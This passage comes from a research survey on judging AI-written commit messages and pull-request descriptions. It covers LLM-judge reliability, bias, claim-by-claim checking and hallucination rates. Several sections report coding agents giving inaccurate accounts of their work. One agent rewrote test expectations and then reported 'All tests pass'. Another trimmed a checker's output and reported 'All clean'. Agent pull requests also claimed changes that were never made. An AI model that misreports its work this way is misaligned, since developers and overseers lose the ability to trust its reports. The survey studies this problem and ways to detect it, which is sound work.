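Here s_A and s_B stand for the quality of the two sources, and β for how much judges favor each additional word. If β is large and the gap between s_A and s_B shrinks towards zero, length explains most of the preference. However, the adjustment also discounts additional words that carry information. For the invoice commit, a message that mentions the removed retry has to be longer than one that doesn't, and the adjustment would treat part of that useful content as padding.

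## Can a language model replace the human judges?

Six developers took about six days to rate 800 commit messages for Zeng and colleagues. GPT-4 took less than an hour, at roughly $0.08 a message. Model judges also come much closer to human ratings than similarity metrics do. The evidence is weaker that they can rank messages that are all fairly good or notice made-up claims, the two abilities that matter most with current generators.

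### How a model judge works

A model judge is an ordinary language model with a carefully written prompt. Setting one up usually takes five steps:

1. Choose what the model will read. Zeng and colleagues supplied the diff and the message. Wan and colleagues added any related issues, pull requests and comments, plus a list of the functions and classes that had changed.
2. Write a scoring guide that defines each quality and explains the scores.
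3. Add worked examples of good and poor messages, a technique called few-shot prompting.
4. Ask the model to reason before it gives a score, which researchers call chain of thought. For message A ("Raise the invoice fetch timeout from 5 to 30 seconds"), it might write that the message covers the new limit, omits the removed retry and gives no reason, then score it 3 out of 4 for "what" and 0 for "why".
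5. Run the prompt several times and average the scores, because models choose their words partly at random.

The scoring guide matters because models tend to give high scores. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) used a Llama model to grade code-review comments and reports that it kept giving 9s and 10s on every criterion. The researchers got more varied scores by describing each criterion in detail and having the model write an ideal comment first.

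Zeng and colleagues tried four models with different combinations of these steps. Asking for reasoning raised GPT-4's rank correlation with people on "why" content from 0.64 to 0.78, but made no real difference on "what" content. Scoring both qualities in one prompt also worked better for "why" than using separate prompts. Adding worked examples to the reasoning prompt did not change either of GPT-4's correlations.

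### Six developers and GPT-4

Each of the 400 commits in the study had two messages, the developer's and a generated one. The six volunteers, all with more than five years of experience, first scored 50 messages separately and discussed their differences. They then rated the other 750 independently, in random order, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They used a scale from 0 (poor) to 4 (excellent) and could open the project's repository. Each message's final human score was the average of the six ratings.

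GPT-4's scores correlated with that average at 0.65 for "what" content and 0.78 for "why". The figures were the same for developers' messages and generated ones. Correlations between pairs of volunteers ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, and Zeng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had reached human-level proficiency.

That comparison favors the model. An average of six ratings contains less random error than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. If any two raters have a correlation of r, one of them should have this correlation with the average of k others:

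expected correlation = r / √((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

The volunteers' pairwise correlations were around 0.67 for "what" and 0.7 for "why". With five other raters, the formula gives about 0.78 and 0.80. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all pairs agree equally well, but it suggests that GPT-4 was about as good as a typical volunteer on "why" and clearly worse on "what".

When scoring "why", GPT-4 saw only the diff and a message with any issue links removed, so it could judge how well the message explained a reason but had little way to check the reason itself. Some of its agreement with the human judges may also come from the easy distinction between messages that give a reason and messages that give none. GPT-4's average "why" score for a set of 342 developer-written messages was only 1.42 out of 4.

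Ren and colleagues gave their two human raters the linked issue along with the diff, so the raters could give a lower score when the issue contradicted the stated reason for a change. A model judge would need both to do the same.

### How much did the range of quality help?

The deliberately poor messages in the generated set may have made GPT-4's task easier, but they can't be the main reason for its results, since it did equally well on the developers' messages. However, those messages also vary widely, from "fix a bug" to full explanations.

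Messages from current models are more alike. A standard formula estimates what happens to a correlation r when the spread of quality shrinks to a fraction u of its former size:

new correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If a language model's scores correlate with human scores at r = 0.65, halving the spread of scores lowers the correlation to about 0.39. A judge that reliably separates "fix invoice timeout" from a full explanation could therefore be poor at telling which of two strong models writes better messages.

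An overall correlation can also hide which items the judge and the human raters agree on. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) proposes grouping items by how closely the human raters agreed with each other and measuring the judge's agreement with them separately in each group. A judge that matches people only on the messages that all six raters scored alike is of little help with the disputed ones.

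### Repeats, paraphrases and authorship

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's scores were stable:

| Test | What the researchers compared | "What" | "Why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Three scores for the same message | 97% of pairs within one point | 92% of pairs within one point |
| Robustness | A message and two paraphrases of it | 94% of pairs within one point | 97% of pairs within one point |
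| Fairness | Average scores of developers' messages and of GPT-4's paraphrases | Paraphrases 0.08 higher | Paraphrases 0.08 higher |

A one-point tolerance is generous because one point separates "acceptable" from "good". Repeated scores were identical about three-quarters of the time.

The researchers warn against treating 3.78 as better than 3.71 because repeated scores for one message typically varied by 0.24. That warning is sound for single messages, but averaging over 400 messages shrinks random variation of that size to about 0.01. The larger risks are that another sample of commits would give a different result, and that the judge favors one kind of writer on every commit.

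The fairness test found little sign of such favoritism, but it covered only differences in wording. The researchers also found 25 pairs of messages, one by a developer and one by a model, that people had scored equally on "what". GPT-4 gave the developers' messages an average of 3.40 and the models' 3.72. With only 25 pairs, this is weak evidence of favoritism, but a gap of 0.32 points would be enough to decide many comparisons between people and models. In 40 pairs that people had scored equally on "why", GPT-4 gave both the developers' and the models' messages an average of 0.85. Most of those messages must have given hardly any reason for the change, so this result is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 favors reasons written by models.

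A model that scores consistently can still be inaccurate. At its most predictable setting, Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, gave almost exactly the same scores every time, but its best correlation with people on "why" was 0.67. The judges also used the scale differently. On the same 342 developer-written messages, Qwen2.5 gave an average "why" score of 2.35, while QwQ, a smaller model from the same company, gave 1.16. A benchmark that changes its judge therefore has to rescore all the old messages.

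In *LLMs as Evaluators*, Kumar, Sankar and colleagues (2025) gave two evaluation tasks to GPT-4o, Mistral Large and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They concluded that the models could identify relevant commit messages and aligned well with human judgment. This extends the finding to more models, though identifying a relevant message is probably easier than grading several relevant ones.

### Five yes/no questions

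For the CommitSuite benchmark, Wan and colleagues replaced rating scales with five yes-or-no questions. They argued that this format suits automated judging better and avoids the conflict between completeness and conciseness. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, received no worked examples.

To check the judge, three developers labeled 300 generated messages and settled their disagreements in a meeting. The judge's agreement with the settled labels was 0.849 (Cohen's kappa), compared with an average of 0.817 between pairs of developers. As with GPT-4, this comparison favors the judge, because settled labels are easier to match than another developer's individual labels.

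The overall figure hides large differences between the questions. The published precision, recall and accuracy for each question are enough to work out the underlying counts:

| Criterion | Question for the judge | Messages that people failed | Of these, passed by the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Does it contain a "why"? | 179 | 7 | 0.90 |
| Comprehensiveness | Does it contain a "what" and cover all affected files? | 169 | 8 | 0.88 |
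| Non-redundancy | Is it free of repetition and useless content? | 101 | 35 | 0.66 |
| Authenticity | Is it free of changes that are not in the code? | 48 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Logicality | Is it reasonable and logical? | 184 | 14 | 0.89 |

The model judge was worst at catching padding and invented changes, the two faults most likely to make a fluent message a poor one. It passed about a third of the messages that people found redundant and a fifth of those that described changes the code did not contain.

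Most of the 48 messages with invented changes probably came from older tools. On the full test of 1,000 commits, the judge failed 24% to 76% of the older tools' messages for authenticity, but at most 1.5% of any language model's. The check on 300 messages therefore provides little evidence of how well the judge catches a strong model's subtler errors.

Like the rating scales, the questions can miss invented reasons. Message C, which gives a slow payment provider as the reason for the change, would pass even on authenticity, because the slow provider is not itself a change to the code. Checking each claim separately catches such errors more directly.

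Yes/no questions also can't rank generators whose messages nearly all pass, as those of every language model in the test did.

### Do newer judges do better?

Zeng and colleagues chose GPT-4, which dates from 2023, as their judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 newer judges, some released as late as March 2026, on three general benchmarks. MT-Bench records which of two chatbot answers experts preferred. JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, including mathematics and coding problems. The table gives kappa for four of the judges.

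| Judge | Released | MT-Bench (preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Newer models were far better at recognizing a correct answer but only slightly better at predicting which answer people would prefer. Human preferences are noisy, which limits how well any judge can predict them. For commit messages, this suggests that a 2026 model would be much better than GPT-4 at noticing that a diff contains no rounding, but not necessarily better at predicting which of two accurate messages a developer would choose.

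The judges' rankings also changed between tasks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a high rank on a general leaderboard is a poor reason to choose a judge for commit messages.

*FLOWSTEP* (2026), which tests models on writing steps for GitHub's automation service, offers a closer comparison. Its model judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1. The best judge's agreement with human labels was 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, compared with 0.82 between people. *FLOWSTEP* recommends using model judges for a first pass, with people to calibrate them and settle hard cases.

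### A fairer test of replacement

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a better standard for "as good as a person". It needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items, and leaves out one rater at a time:

1. For each item, measure how close the left-out rater and the model each come to the remaining raters.
2. Count the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the left-out person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
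3. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a small allowance, which reflects the higher cost of human work.
4. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

This removes the advantage that GPT-4 had in the commit-message study, because the model and the person are scored against the same target. Zeng and colleagues' data would suit the test, since all six volunteers rated the same messages.

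Models often fail the test. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to datasets in which different people rate different items. This version replaces one human rating per item with the model's and checks whether the group's agreement falls by more than a set margin. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, the models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with a standard reasoning prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. The result depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of text is weak evidence that a model would pass on another.

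### Judges that prefer their own writing

A judge that gives high marks to its own messages may be biased, or its messages may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates these explanations by comparing the judge's scores with trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers. Where gold judgments are missing, other models can provide the comparison. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the win rate a model family gets from its own judge with the rate it gets from other judges. The family's own judge gave a win rate 3.8 percentage points higher for Gemma, 2.6 points higher for Llama and 2.8 points lower for Qwen.

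*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference bias in 20 models, using only pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. The bias is how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose another model's answer in both orders. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose its own answer 57% of the time and another model's 34% of the time, a bias of 0.23. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models', and three showed almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored other models' answers most strongly, with a bias of −0.23.

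These figures come from general questions and depend on two models' opinions of which answers are equally good. They are still a reason to check for bias in any commit-message study that uses the same model to write and judge messages. DeepSeek-V3 did both in CommitSuite but showed no sign of favoring itself. It gave its own messages the lowest rationality score of the six language models, and a version of it was among the three nearly unbiased models Yang and colleagues found.

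A judge from the same company as the generator may not be independent enough. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of image captions, found that Qwen-based models mostly favored captions by other Qwen-based models.

### Judges that prefer length

Generated messages are usually longer than developers' messages, so a judge biased toward length would favor them. Recent evidence on this bias looks contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict, at most about 0.01 for any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a clear preference for longer answers in Gemini and Llama judges, a slight preference for shorter ones in Claude, and almost no length preference in GPT-4o.

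The methods probably explain the difference. *Judging the Judges* used pairs in which one answer had extra filler, while Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs, in which the longer answer may be better, worse or equally good. The filler test is more relevant to commit messages. A benchmark designer could easily repeat it by adding "to improve overall reliability and maintainability" to message A and checking whether its score rises.

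Longer answers can also deserve to win. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research that found longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. It also describes a way to correct for length by comparing answers of matched length. Like a statistical adjustment for length, matching can discount words that carry useful detail.

### Panels and human audits

Some remedies for bias need only a different prompt. Yang and colleagues had judges choose between two answers on each of five qualities and took the majority, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% among the most biased models. Some judges also favor an answer because of its position. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the most repeatable judges that Norman and colleagues tested, but also among the most biased by position. Researchers therefore usually show a judge both orders when it compares two messages.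 However, *Judging the Judges* found that swapping the order lowered three models' accuracy by 6.5 to 11 percentage points on deliberately misleading comparisons, so remedies need testing too.

Another option is a panel of judges from different companies, leaving out any judge related to the generator being scored. A panel also shows how much a result depends on one judge. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for code review, reports a kappa of 0.75 when its judge was validated against a written rubric, and 0.62 in a cross-check with a second judge. But a panel can't supply missing information, so five judges that read only the diff could all accept the slow payment provider.

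A more skeptical view comes from *commit message llm ranking*, a web post by a programmer who chose between two models' messages at each commit, 211 times in all. The programmer argues that model judges miss what makes a commit message good, such as precision, correct scope and "no fluff". The ranking is imprecise, since each of its 37 models took part in only about 11 comparisons. However, a scoring guide could ask for those qualities by name. Comparing a model judge's choices with about 100 of the programmer's own would then help show whether the judge applies them as the programmer does.

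An audit of that size should use messages from the generators under test, because a judge that catches an old tool's errors may miss a new model's. It should also include messages that the judge passed. In the CommitSuite check, the judge failed 38 of the 48 messages with invented changes for authenticity, so people reading only those it failed would have missed the other 10.

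## How can one check that a description is true of the code?

A single score for a whole description can hide one false statement among several true ones. Checking the statements separately avoids this and shows which one is wrong. The method has four steps:

1. List the significant changes in the diff, ideally before reading any description of it.
2. Split the description into claims, each making one statement that could be true or false.
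3. Look for evidence on each claim in the diff and the repository, and label the claim supported, contradicted or unsettled.
4. Mark which of the listed changes the description mentions.

These steps give two scores:

claim precision = supported claims / all claims

coverage = significant changes mentioned / all significant changes

The invoice commit has two significant changes, the longer timeout and the removed retry. Its descriptions score as follows:

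| Description | Claim precision | Unsettled claims | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A (timeout raised from 5 to 30 seconds) | 1/1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Message B ("fix invoice rounding") | 0/1 | 0 | 0/2 |
| Message C (message A plus the slow payment provider) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| "invoice fetch: 30s timeout, no retry" | 2/2 | 0 | 2/2 |
| "Improve the robustness and overall reliability of invoice handling across the billing system" | 0/1 | 1 | 0/2 |

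Message C shows why unsettled claims need their own column. If a benchmark ignored them, message C would score 1/1 and look as accurate as message A. If it reported only 1/2, message C would look the same as a message with one correct claim and one that the diff contradicts.

Claim precision should also be measured alongside coverage, because a description can avoid false claims by making very few. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that rewarding only the absence of false claims favors omission. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only the supporting import. A good correction would flag that place and keep the other six. Deleting the whole claim would also remove the error, but it would lose the true information about the other six places.

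The scores depend on how finely the rater splits a description. If a model writes "Raise the invoice fetch timeout from 5 to 60 seconds" and gets one detail wrong, the description scores 0/1 as a single claim but 2/3 when split into three (the timeout rose, the old limit was 5, the new limit is 60). A model could also raise its precision by adding trivial truths such as "Edit `fetch_invoice()`". A benchmark therefore needs a fixed rule for splitting. It should also report the share of descriptions with at least one false claim, because adding trivial truths can't improve that figure.

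*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule of that kind to code-review comments written by models. If the diff doesn't fully support every claim in a comment, the whole comment counts as a "hallucination", the usual term for content that a model has made up. The paper's model judge reached a precision and recall of 0.85 on comments from Atlassian, a software company, at an average cost of $0.009 per comment. These results are encouraging, but the judge gave each comment a single score from 0 to 4 instead of judging each claim, and review comments criticize a change more than they describe it.

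### Claims that the diff cannot settle

Some true and important claims about a change have no evidence in the diff:

| Claim about the invoice change | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| "Raises the timeout from 5 to 30 seconds" | The diff |
| "Matches the timeout of the other fetch functions" | The rest of the repository |
| "Large invoices now download" | A run of the new code |
| "All tests pass" | The log of a test run on this version |
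| "The payment provider slowed down" | An issue, a conversation or the developer |

The last claim states a reason, which is harder to check than the other claims. A checker can usually settle the others if it has the right material. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives rules for model judges that see only a pull request's description and diff. The rules exclude statements that someone would have to run the code to check, such as "no longer raises" an error, unless a pattern in the diff directly implies them. They also exclude statements that depend on earlier code the diff doesn't show.

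Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, tried to measure whether pull requests contain evidence that someone tested the change. A diff alone can't show this, so their tool also retrieved the results of the project's automated checks, the linked issue and the list of files in the repository. A model answered three of the four questions, citing evidence from that material as required. The tool's answers matched the human labels 4% to 60% of the time, depending on the question, against a target of 80%. The human raters barely agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.15). Dautovi and Wu conclude that the model's verdicts partly reflected how a pull request was presented rather than the testing behind it.

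A script can check some claims about tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares an agent's final message with the log of commands it ran and counts the runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed but had run none.

Even a log can support a misleading claim. In a case from *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent decided that its program's current behavior was correct, ran a final test "with correct expectations" and reported "All tests pass". An independent grader then failed the work. A checker that looked only for a passing test would accept the agent's report, though most readers would take it to mean that the program worked.

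Yang and colleagues checked coding agents' reports to developers against full records of what the agents had done. Of 435 sampled reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In another of their cases, an agent cut a code checker's output down to a line stating that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied, then reported "All clean". The line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found an error.

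Yang and colleagues also built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra a list of common error patterns and the agent's records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. With a one-line request instead, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The published figures imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims in this test were unfaithful, a claim precision of about 79%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. The reports also come from sessions that developers chose to publish, and they were written for the agent's own user rather than as pull-request descriptions, although an agent may draw on the same mistaken beliefs for both.

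### False statements in commit messages

The most direct evidence on commit messages comes from *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025). They fine-tuned CCT5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CommitBench. They chose fine-tuning because it gave higher BLEU scores than prompting the same general models or larger ones. Each model wrote messages for the same 268 commits, for a total of 804 messages.

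Two of the researchers labeled the messages with a decision tree:

1. If the message meant the same as the developer's, they counted it as free of hallucination.
2. If the meaning differed, they asked whether the message conflicted with the code, the task or itself. A message with no conflict was either a valid alternative or merely uninformative.
3. If there was a conflict, they recorded its type. The types were a mismatch with the code, faulty logic within the message, text copied from the diff, text that did not do the job of a commit message, and anything else.

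A message was marked "unsure" if checking it required knowledge of the project. Between 14.2% (Qwen2.5) and 21.6% of each model's messages contained a hallucination, which the paper rounds to about 20%. Mismatches with the code were the most common type, and faulty logic and off-task text were rare.

The researchers had difficulty agreeing on the labels. In two pilot rounds, their kappa for commit messages was 0.30 and then 0.38. It rose to 0.96 after they discussed their disagreements, and they then divided the remaining messages and checked each other's work. The lower figures better reflect how hard the judgment is for two people working separately.

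One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. A model generated the message "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3" for a change to Nomad, a program that schedules work across servers. Liu and colleagues count this message as false because they read the change as adding support for versions below 3. But the old code read the file the same way for every version. The new code keeps that method for versions below 3 and adds a different one for version 3 and above. The developer also wrote that the change supports version 3. The generated message was therefore right about the version, and only the word "fix" is debatable.

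The 20% figure is also a poor estimate for current models. The three models were small, and their training on developers' messages may have taught them to include details that the diff doesn't contain. In the CommitSuite test, the model judge found invented changes in at most 1.5% of any large language model's messages, though it had missed a fifth of such errors in an earlier check.

Liu and colleagues then tested 26 automatic measures as hallucination detectors. Two compared the message with the developer's, three measured the similarity between the message and the code, and the other 21 used signals from inside a model, such as its confidence in each word or how much each part of the diff influenced the output. They scored each detector by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false message as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one (0.5 for random guessing).

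| Detector | AUC on commit messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best single measure (similarity between message and code) | 0.62 | – |
| Combination of measures that use the developer's message | 0.68 | 76.0% |
| Combination of measures that don't | 0.75 | 78.9% |
| Combination drawn from all measures | 0.75 | 77.8% |

The combinations work better than any single measure and need no human reference. However, their accuracy is no better than that of a detector that never flags a hallucination, since about 80% of the messages had none. The researchers also fitted the combinations to the labeled messages, so if they scored them on the same messages, an AUC of 0.75 is optimistic. None of the 26 measures involved asking a model to check each claim against the diff.

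### Mismatched descriptions in agents' pull requests

Gong and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, using a program to look for mismatches in 23,247 closed pull requests by five coding agents, all from the AIDev dataset. The program gave each description a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

- **Scope** is whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed.
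- **File types** is whether the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among the files changed.
- **Task type** is whether the wording fits the kind of work, such as a bug fix or a new feature.

None of the three parts checks whether a description's claims are true. The description "fix invoice rounding" would probably score well because both it and the change are short, it names no file type, and it uses a word that suits a bug fix. The program is better at catching descriptions that mention new tests when the change contains none.

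The program flagged 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61. To choose that threshold and test the score, two of the researchers labeled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.89. The program's precision was 0.74 and its recall was 0.55. These figures are consistent with the program flagging 23 of 42 misaligned requests in the sample and wrongly flagging 8 others.

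The true rate of misaligned descriptions is therefore probably higher than 1.7%. Correcting for false alarms and misses gives about 2.4%:

1.7% × 0.74 / 0.55 ≈ 2.4%

Even this estimate may be too low, because the sample contained a higher proportion of low-scoring requests than the full dataset and so gives too little weight to errors among the requests that the program passed. If the program missed errors in 19 of every 569 requests it passed across the dataset, as it did in the sample, the rate would be about 4.6%. That figure could be too high if the sample also contained a higher proportion of borderline cases. Both estimates exclude partially aligned descriptions.

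The flagged share was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor, and less than 1% for Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Devin.

Gong and colleagues also tried measuring how similar each description is in meaning to its diff. This method flagged 60% of pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the labeled sample were correct. This is a reason to doubt the inference in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) that the high similarity between agents' descriptions and diffs suggests the descriptions are generally consistent with the code.

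The researchers sorted 432 partially or fully misaligned pull requests into eight types. The most common fault, found in 45.4% of the 432, was claiming changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text. These shares partly reflect how the researchers found the requests, because the program had flagged 374 of the 974 they read by hand, and it is good at detecting missing files.

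### Why 1.7% and 20% are not comparable

It would be easy to conclude from the two studies that coding agents are about twelve times as truthful as commit-message generators. But they measured different things, as did Yang and colleagues:

| | Liu and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Commit message | Title and body of a pull request | Report on a piece of work |
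| Writer | Small model that saw only the diff | Agent that made the change | Agent that did the work |
| Who checked | People read every message | A program scored every request | People compared claims with records |
| What counted | Any conflict with the code, the task or itself | A low overall score | Any false or unsupported claim |
| Share with a fault | 14% to 22% | 1.7% | 37% |

Length matters too. If each claim has a probability p of being false, independently of the others, a text with n claims has this probability of containing at least one false claim:

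1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a one-claim message is faulty 5% of the time and a ten-claim description 40% of the time, although the writer is equally reliable in both. Real errors are not independent. In the data from Yang and colleagues, about 21% of claims were unfaithful and reports averaged nearly six claims, so 73% of reports would have had a fault if errors were independent. The actual share was about half that, because unfaithful claims clustered in some reports. Claim precision removes most of the effect of length, and reporting it together with the share of faulty texts would make studies easier to compare.

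### Did false descriptions cost agents their merges?

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest, a gap of 51.7 percentage points. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in agents, while noting that their data can't establish a cause. Most of the gap comes from one agent. Copilot made 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and only 8 of those were merged:

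| Pull requests | Flagged and merged | Not flagged and merged | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 28% | 80% | 52 |
| Copilot only | 3% | 59% | 56 |
| All except Copilot | 62% | 82% | 20 |

The last row comes from removing Copilot's requests from the published counts. Among the other agents, only Codex had a statistically significant gap (62.5% against 87.2%).

Copilot probably got this result because many of its flagged pull requests were unfinished. Copilot opens a draft pull request when it starts work, and until October 2025 it used the user's prompt as the first title, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025). It replaced the body with a summary of its changes only when it finished, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports pull request templates* (2025). The AIDev pull requests date from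 January to August 2025, so if Copilot stopped early on one, it could leave a title asking for a feature above an empty diff. A program or a rater would record this as a claim about changes that the agent never made, and maintainers would have nothing to merge.

This explanation fits Gong and colleagues' advice to reviewers, which is to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for text such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or "I'm starting to work on it". Other studies of rejected agent pull requests also found unfinished work. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counts requests with no commits among 23 rejections caused by agent failures, and *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) gives an example titled "testing DO NOT MERGE". *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) found no explanation from reviewers for 67.9%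 of the 654 rejected requests it examined, so it is usually impossible to tell whether a description played any part.

Gong and colleagues found that flagged descriptions were still linked to rejection after they controlled for the agent, the type of task, the number of files and the amount of code changed. But these controls don't include whether the agent had finished. Controlling for the agent adjusts for Copilot's lower overall merge rate, but not for the difference between its finished and abandoned requests.

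The difference in merge times is even less certain. Merged requests took an average of 55.8 hours if they were flagged and 16.0 hours if they were not. But the breakdown by agent covers only 112 of the 115 merged flagged requests, and its averages imply a mean of about 34 hours. The three missing requests seem to have been very slow and to account for much of the difference.

A new study could avoid most of these problems by excluding empty diffs and scoring each description as it stood when the agent asked for a review. Unfinished pull requests may also be less common now, since GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* says Copilot can work on a branch before anyone opens one.

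### Planting errors to test the checker

Anyone who uses a model to check claims needs to know how many false claims it misses. This is hard to measure with real errors because nobody has a complete list of them. The alternative is to take a true description, make one part of it false and test whether the model detects the error.

To build CodeFuse-CommitEval, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite developers' commit messages according to seven rules, then discard rewrites that it judged might still be accurate. This left 19,967 false messages and 32,160 originals. A manual check of 700 of the messages labeled false confirmed that 694 were. Six open models then judged whether each message matched its diff.

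The paper's results imply that the models passed about 86% of the true messages and caught about 64% of the false ones, on average. The abstract reports these figures as a recall of 85.95% and a specificity of 63.8%, but states that the models were better at spotting false messages than at recognizing true ones. The paper's accuracy figures and its detection rates for each type of error fit only if "recall" is the share of true messages that the models passed.

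The table gives the share of planted errors caught by Kimi K2, the best of the six models at catching them, and the average share for all six. The examples are invented, based on message A.

| Planted error | Example | Kimi K2 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong file | "Raise the invoice fetch timeout in `login.py`" | 91% | 73% |
| Wrong component | "Raise the login timeout from 5 to 30 seconds" | 92% | 69% |
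| Extra change | Message A plus "and log failed requests" | 94% | 66% |
| Wrong operation | "Remove the invoice fetch timeout" | 82% | 66% |
| Missing change | Message A itself, which omits the retry | 85% | 64% |
| Wrong function | "Raise the timeout in `send_invoice()`" | 82% | 61% |
| Wrong purpose | "Raise the invoice fetch timeout to reduce server load" | 67% | 47% |

The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 22% of the planted errors overall, which lowered the averages. False purposes were the hardest type of error for every model except Qwen, which caught wrong function names least often. When Zhang and colleagues added 20 lines of surrounding code to each part of the diff, five of the six models caught fewer errors.

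Asking Kimi K2 to reason step by step raised its detection rate from 85% to 92%, but it also wrongly flagged 22% of the true messages, up from 17%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common false descriptions are. If a share q of them is false, the share of alarms that are correct is:

(q × detection rate) / (q × detection rate + (1 − q) × false-alarm rate)

If 20% of descriptions were false, about half of the ones Kimi flagged would actually be false. If only 2% were false, about one in thirteen of its warnings would be correct, and people would soon stop reading them. A checker's results on a balanced test set are therefore a poor guide to how useful it would be on real pull requests.

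Planted errors are probably also easier to spot than real ones. Claude Sonnet 4 filtered the messages by comparing each with its own summary of the diff. It kept a false message only if it found a difference, which removed the subtlest errors, and a true message only if the two matched, which removed many of the originals that a checker might wrongly flag. The results are better suited to comparing checkers, or to finding the types of error a checker misses, than to predicting how a checker will perform in practice.

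A benchmark can run a smaller version of this test on its own commits. For the invoice change, the designer could start with the accurate "invoice fetch: 30s timeout, no retry" and make these altered copies:

| Altered copy | What a good checker should report |
|---|---|
| "invoice fetch: 5s timeout, no retry" | Claim precision falls to 1/2 |
| "invoice fetch: 30s timeout" | Coverage falls to 1/2 |
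| "invoice fetch: 30s timeout, no retry, all tests pass" | One unsettled claim, unless a test log is available |
| "may change how invoices are fetched" | Coverage falls to 0/2 |

The last copy follows a suggestion by Yang and colleagues to compare overstated, faithful and overly cautious reports of the same work. A checker that looks only for false claims would pass the cautious copy, because it contains almost no claims that could be wrong.

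## How can a stated reason be judged when the code does not contain it?

A checker that has only the diff and the issue cannot tell whether the payment provider in message C is slow. A benchmark could leave every such reason unjudged, but it would then ignore the part of a description that readers would find hardest to work out for themselves. In *Developers' Need for the Rationale of Code Commits*, Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant (2022) found that developers sometimes give up searching for the reason behind a commit. Yet they note from earlier research that the reason is what developers most often need from a project's history.

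### Two companies, one diff

Suppose two companies run the same billing program, and a developer at each commits the invoice change. At the first company, the issue is the familiar one that large invoices take 20 seconds to render, and the payment provider has not slowed down. At the second, invoices render quickly, and the issue is that the payment provider now takes 20 seconds to respond. Both developers raise the limit from 5 to 30 seconds and remove the retry, so the two diffs are identical.

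Message D is a new description: "Raise the invoice fetch timeout from 5 to 30 seconds because large invoices take 20 seconds to render".

| Stated reason | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Message A: none | – | – |
| Message C: the payment provider slowed down | False | True |
| Message D: large invoices take 20 seconds to render | True | False |

The argument against judging reasons from the diff has three premises and a conclusion:

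1. Developers can make the same diff for different reasons.
2. A judge that receives only the diff and the message has the same input at both companies. Apart from random variation, it therefore gives message C the same score at both.
3. The reason in message C is false at one company and true at the other.
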